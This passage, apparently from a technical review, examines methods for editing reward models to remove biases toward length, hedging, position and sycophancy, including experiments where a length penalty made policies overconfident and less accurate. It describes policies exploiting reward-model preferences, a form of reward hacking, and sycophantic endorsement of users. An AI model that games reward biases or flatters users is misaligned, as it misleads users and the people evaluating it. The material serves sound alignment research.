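The researchers tried this on five reward models. The edit narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and padded answers, both in the older model that favored padding and in the newer ones that penalized it. They also tested hedging by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. Before the edit, all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Afterward, each scored direct answers higher on questions where it could already identify the correct answer, and hedged answers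 higher where it couldn't. Removing the blanket preference for directness seems to have uncovered this more sensible pattern.

The method also reduced position bias, a preference based on the order of the answer options. But it had little success with sycophancy or with sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. The paper suggests that these biases depend too much on context for one direction to capture them. That seems plausible for sycophancy, because the same words of agreement can be flattery in one conversation and correct in another.

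If a policy stays sycophantic after training with a reward model edited in this way, the edit may not have removed the reward model's preference for sycophancy. The researcher needs to confirm that the preference is gone before attributing the sycophancy to the policy itself.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested how penalizing length in the reward affects training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a public Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran four seeds each for λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs at λ = 0 and λ = 8.

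| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

On TriviaQA, the policy writes its own answers to factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the shifts in both, rather than ordinary RLHF.

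Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that suppressing one feature redirects optimization toward others correlated with it. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor answers without hedges.

The experiment is good evidence of the side effect, but weaker evidence for that explanation. Hedges add tokens, so the length penalty could make a policy sound more certain even if the reward model didn't score confident answers higher. Training with only the length penalty and KL term would test this. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model's scoring wouldn't be needed to explain the rise.

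The penalty also may not have removed a bias. The researchers chose λ in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favored longer responses. In the math test from *One Bias After Another*, the same reward model was less accurate when the correct answer was padded. If it also gives padded responses lower scores in ordinary conversation, the penalty strengthened an existing preference for brevity.

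Sycophancy did not change significantly, though there was some reason to expect it would. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A reward for brevity could therefore favor endorsement, but a correlation in one set of responses doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on that reward will endorse users more often.

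### How an edit can turn out

Lamparth and colleagues classify edits by comparing the policy trained with the edited reward to the one trained with the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one they targeted.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
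| Stayed the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If factual accuracy is the measure of true quality, the length-penalty experiment is a harmful substitution. The classification is strict because a change in another behavior counts whether it is an increase or a decrease. A length edit that raised quality and also reduced flattery would be a contaminated success, though most developers would be pleased with it.

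Overcorrection can occur because the edit subtracted too much or because the feature was partly useful. Repeating the edit at several strengths can help distinguish these causes. If quality improves with a weaker edit, the original edit was too strong, but if quality falls at every strength, the feature was probably partly useful.

The outcome can also depend on which answers the researcher used to estimate the weight. Real reward models aren't linear, so the weight on length may differ between short chat replies and long essays. A subtraction based on the chat replies could be too strong or too weak for the essays.

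### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from a reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers before and after an edit can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the measure also uses the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the test answers, the reward model and the edit the same, and changes only the starting policy.

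A small invented case shows how this works. Each answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy. Among the starting policy's answers, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. True quality is accuracy alone. The original reward is

length + 0.5 × confidence + accuracy,

and the edit removes the first term. With bell curves and a linear reward, the earlier approximation for drift, Cov₀(g, r)/β, is exact. If β = 1, removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and average accuracy by minus *its* correlation with length.

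| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in all four cases. The test results are also identical, because they don't depend on the starting policy. With policy C, long answers tended to be more accurate and less confident, so the reward for length had raised accuracy and lowered confidence, and the edit removed both effects.

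The changes in confidence would be the same if the reward ignored confidence instead of giving it a weight of 0.5. A new behavior after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the reward model had a second, hidden preference, because the edit may only have removed something that was counteracting that behavior.

Comparing the result with the starting policy helps here. If the reward ignored confidence, policy C's average would go from −0.4 back to its starting level of 0. With the weight of 0.5, it goes from 0.1 to 0.5. In the length-penalty experiment, confidence rose above the starting level, so the penalized reward as a whole pushed it up, through the reward model or the penalty.

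The proof assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they normally do in reward-model benchmarks. Testing the edit on the starting policy's own answers would reveal the correlations in the table. That is an easy improvement, but it can't show what happens with the new kinds of answers that appear during training.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring true quality and the other features in the outputs of both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, the test depends on how well quality is measured and which features are listed, and it will miss an unwanted habit that nobody thought to measure.

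### Thirty published works and two retests

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its mitigation worked. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the drop appeared in the reviewers' own retests. Another 12 tested a policy and reported better quality, but didn't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers.

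These counts show a gap in the evidence and don't establish that the methods failed. Some of the 12 reported improvements may have had no side effects.

The retests used best-of-n with five reward models. One of the two methods, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That drop may overstate the method's success, because the correlation pooled answers to different prompts, as ODIN's apparently did.

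After the edit, the four newer reward models all favored shorter answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. On grade-school math problems, all five favored longer answers. The effect on quality was mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the math problems dropped by 3.6 points with one reward model.

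The other method was the projection from *One Bias After Another*, which some of the same researchers had developed. It did better, improving quality with four of the five reward models.

### Edits that carried over to training

More encouraging results come from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*. Their method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A small network first learns to detect each one in the reward model's internal representation. For each feature, the method then finds the direction C in which the representation varies with it, and edits the last layer's weights:

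edited w = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C.

Setting λ = 1 removes the score's linear dependence on the detected feature. Setting λ = 0.5 leaves half of it, and λ = 1.5 reverses the preference at half its original strength. For each feature, the method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it combines up to four edits for the features that seem to affect the scores most.

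Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain can mislead, because that benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always scored the shorter answer higher would get 100%, so the benchmark can't distinguish removing a length bias from creating the opposite one. Creating the opposite bias is a real possibility, because for one reward model the method selected λ = 1.5 for length on this benchmark.

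Liu and colleagues then trained policies using GRPO with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B, keeping the starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Training | Average words | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Quality, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
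| Qwen3-4B | Original reward model | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward model | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward model | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward model | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward model but only 11 with the edited one, so about four-fifths of the growth depended on what the edit removed. Llama's answers grew by 17 words with the original and shrank by 10 with the edited one. An edited reward could also reduce drift by moving the policy less, and Liu and colleagues don't report KL divergence. But weaker pressure alone wouldn't explain why Llama's answers became shorter than they were before training.

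The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. On 100 prompts, the differences amount to about four answers for Qwen and eight for Llama, and each setting seems to have had only one training run. The sycophancy edit slightly lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks when applied alone to this reward model, so any reduction in sycophancy may have come from edits to other features.

Best-of-n gives cleaner evidence on length, because both versions of the reward model chose from the same answers. With 256 answers per prompt, the edit shortened the selected answers from 265 to 228 words for Qwen and from 267 to 225 for Llama, with almost no change in judged quality. Liu and colleagues write that sycophancy also fell with best-of-n, but their detailed results cover only quality, verbosity and length.

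They came close to testing for the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues found. They asked the judge to flag unsupported confidence in the policies' answers, but they don't report the results. It is somewhat reassuring that the quality rating, which was supposed to reflect correctness and calibration, didn't fall noticeably. But an overall rating of chat answers could miss a loss of factual accuracy that a test like TriviaQA would detect. So these edits could be either successful mitigations or contaminated successes. Publishing the confidence ratings would help settle this without further training.

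### Using an edit to find a cause

If a behavior disappears after training with an edited reward model, the part of the reward that the edit removed was needed to sustain it, at least with that starting policy and training setup. This conclusion holds only if both runs use equal optimization pressure, as in any swap, and the edit removes the preference without reversing it. Penalizing long answers would shorten them even if a preference for length had never caused them to grow longer. λ = 1 is therefore better for finding causes than whichever λ gives the best benchmark score.

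The edit may also remove more than the intended bias. A direction found by comparing padded and concise answers includes every average difference between them, including differences in tone and layout. A useful control is to remove an unrelated direction that changes the scores by a similar amount. If the behavior weakens just as much, the effect wasn't specific to the preference under study.

When a behavior appears only in the edited run, the edit itself may have caused it. For example, a researcher who sees overconfidence only after removing a length bias shouldn't conclude that the policy was overconfident all along, or that the original reward model was encouraging it.

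If the behavior survives the edit, the reward may still favor a correlated feature. Suppose a reward gives length and detail a weight of 0.5 each, both measured in standard deviations, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 in the starting policy's answers. With β = 1 and the same bell-curve assumptions as before, average length rises by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 standard deviations. After an edit that perfectly removes the reward for length, average length still rises by 0.4 standard deviations, nearly half the original increase, because the reward still favors detail.

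If answers still grow longer in training after the edit, the researcher should therefore test the edited reward model before attributing the growth to the training algorithm. The researcher should test it with counterfactual pairs and check whether its scores still rise with length among the policy's ordinary answers to the same prompt. If neither test finds a length preference, the researcher should run the random-reward control next.
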